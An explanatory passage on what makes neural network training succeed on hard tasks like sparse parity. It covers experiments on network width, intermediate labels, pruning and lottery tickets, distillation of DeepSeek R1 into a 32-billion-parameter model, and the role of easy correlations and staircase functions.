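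Width helps less when there is an endless supply of new examples. Barak and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 40-bit inputs in which only three bits mattered, using fresh examples at every step. Wider networks learned faster up to a point, but adding more units beyond that made little difference. If training had been a random search, it should have kept getting faster with width.

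In a smaller experiment, Edelman and colleagues measured how many units a network needed only to find a solution during training. They trained a network of 100 hidden units to compute the parity of five bits out of 50, then removed all but the five units with the largest weights. Five is the smallest number of ReLUs that can represent this parity. When they reset those five units to their starting weights and trained them alone, the smaller network quickly learned the task again. Most groups of five units with new random weights did not. The other 95 units had helped mainly by making it more likely that the network would contain five units with suitable starting weights.

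Edelman and colleagues also tried wide networks on sixteen real datasets, including credit records and physics measurements. Wider networks nearly always did better, especially with few training examples. This is consistent with a parallel search, but the researchers call the results preliminary.

### Showing the network intermediate results

Extra labels can make a task learnable without a larger network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used 28-by-28-pixel pictures, each containing one line that sloped up or down. The network saw several pictures at once and had to compute the parity of their slopes.

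When training used only the final answer, the network learned the task for one or two pictures but made no progress with three, even after 20,000 steps. When training also used the slope of each line, the network learned the task for three and four pictures in at most 2,500 steps. The network was the same in both cases, so its size did not cause the failure.

Labelling each picture doesn't help with a parity of many bits, because the network still has to combine the labels, and for that it needs the partial results. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that gradient descent can learn the parity of an unknown subset of bits in polynomial time if the examples include these partial results. Each step of a running parity depends on at most two inputs, so finding 30 relevant bits at once becomes a series of problems with k = 2. A chain of thought can supply the partial results,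 but only if a person or program has already worked them out.

### How much of a trained network is left over

Pruning removes weights or units from a trained network. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues repeatedly deleted AlexNet's smallest weights and retrained the rest. They reduced it from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy, so about 89% of the weights were unnecessary for the finished network.

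Training may not have needed AlexNet's extra parameters. GoogLeNet started with about as few parameters as AlexNet had after pruning and did better, so much of the excess came from AlexNet's design.

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin tested more directly what the extra weights contribute. In 2018, they trained small image classifiers, pruned them, reset the remaining weights to their original starting values and trained again. Networks with less than 10 to 20% of the weights often matched the full network's accuracy, but did worse if they started from new random values. As in the parity experiment, a small network could learn the task from a good starting point, but the researchers had to train the full network to find it.

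Distillation provides similar evidence for large language models. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 compares two ways of training the same model of 32 billion parameters. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The other was to imitate about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The scores are for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students:

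| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 47.0% |
| Trained to imitate R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% |

The small model clearly had the capacity to perform better than it did after its own reinforcement learning. But R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, only slightly more than the small model's 32 billion. Better training also closed the gap within months. In March 2025, Alibaba reported 79.5% for QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning from a different starting point. A large teacher made it easier to find good weights for the small model, but this comparison can't show that one was necessary.

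### Easy correlations

Sutskever suggested that gradient descent succeeds because natural data contain easy correlations, which help a network find harder ones. In his account, a network first learns the most obvious relationships between input and output and assigns a few hidden units to detect them. Those units then make more complicated relationships detectable. Parity would be hard to learn because it has no easy correlations to start from.

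Later work by Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues, which Edelman and colleagues cite, makes this more precise for functions that are sums of parities. If we write bits as +1 and −1, the parity of several bits is their product. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is called a staircase because each term adds only one new bit to the previous term. A network can first detect x₁ alone, then use it to find x₂, and then x₃. If the function is just x₁x₂x₃, the network has to find all three bits at once.

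Abbe and colleagues define the leap of a function as the largest number of new bits that the network has to find at once. They conjecture that training time grows as n² if the leap is one or two, and as n to the power of the leap if it is larger, where n is the number of input bits. If ten of 784 bits are relevant, the predicted training time is about 600,000 for a full staircase and 9 × 10²⁸ for a single parity, ignoring constant factors. Both functions depend on the same ten bits, so the number of relevant inputs doesn't determine how hard a function is to learn.

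Changing the inputs can also create correlations that are easy to detect. Suppose three bits matter and each bit is 1 a quarter of the time instead of half. Their total is odd 37.5% of the time when a given relevant bit is 0, and 62.5% of the time when it is 1. Irrelevant bits don't affect this probability, so a network can identify each relevant bit separately. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently from favourable inputs. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a much wider class of functions, in which any two possible targets are almost independent. The gradient contains little information about such a target unless the distribution of inputs is carefully tuned. The paper adds that a computer can often derive favourable examples from unfavourable ones.

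Some evidence suggests that networks learn real images in this order. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2019 that, early in training, a linear classifier could account for almost all of a network's improvement. The network learned more complicated patterns later. This fits Sutskever's account, but it doesn't show that the network needed the simple patterns to find the complicated ones.

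Experiments on sparse parity show that training can sometimes succeed without easy correlations. With random bits, no group of fewer than k bits correlates with the answer, yet Barak and colleagues trained networks that still found the k relevant bits. They also trained a deep network to nearly perfect accuracy on a parity task where training one layer at a time did no better than chance. So a network doesn't always have to learn a useful simple function before a complicated one. But these successes involved only a few relevant bits, and the computation needed rises so steeply with k that training on a task with dozens of relevant inputs would still need easier correlations, intermediate labels or a different algorithm.
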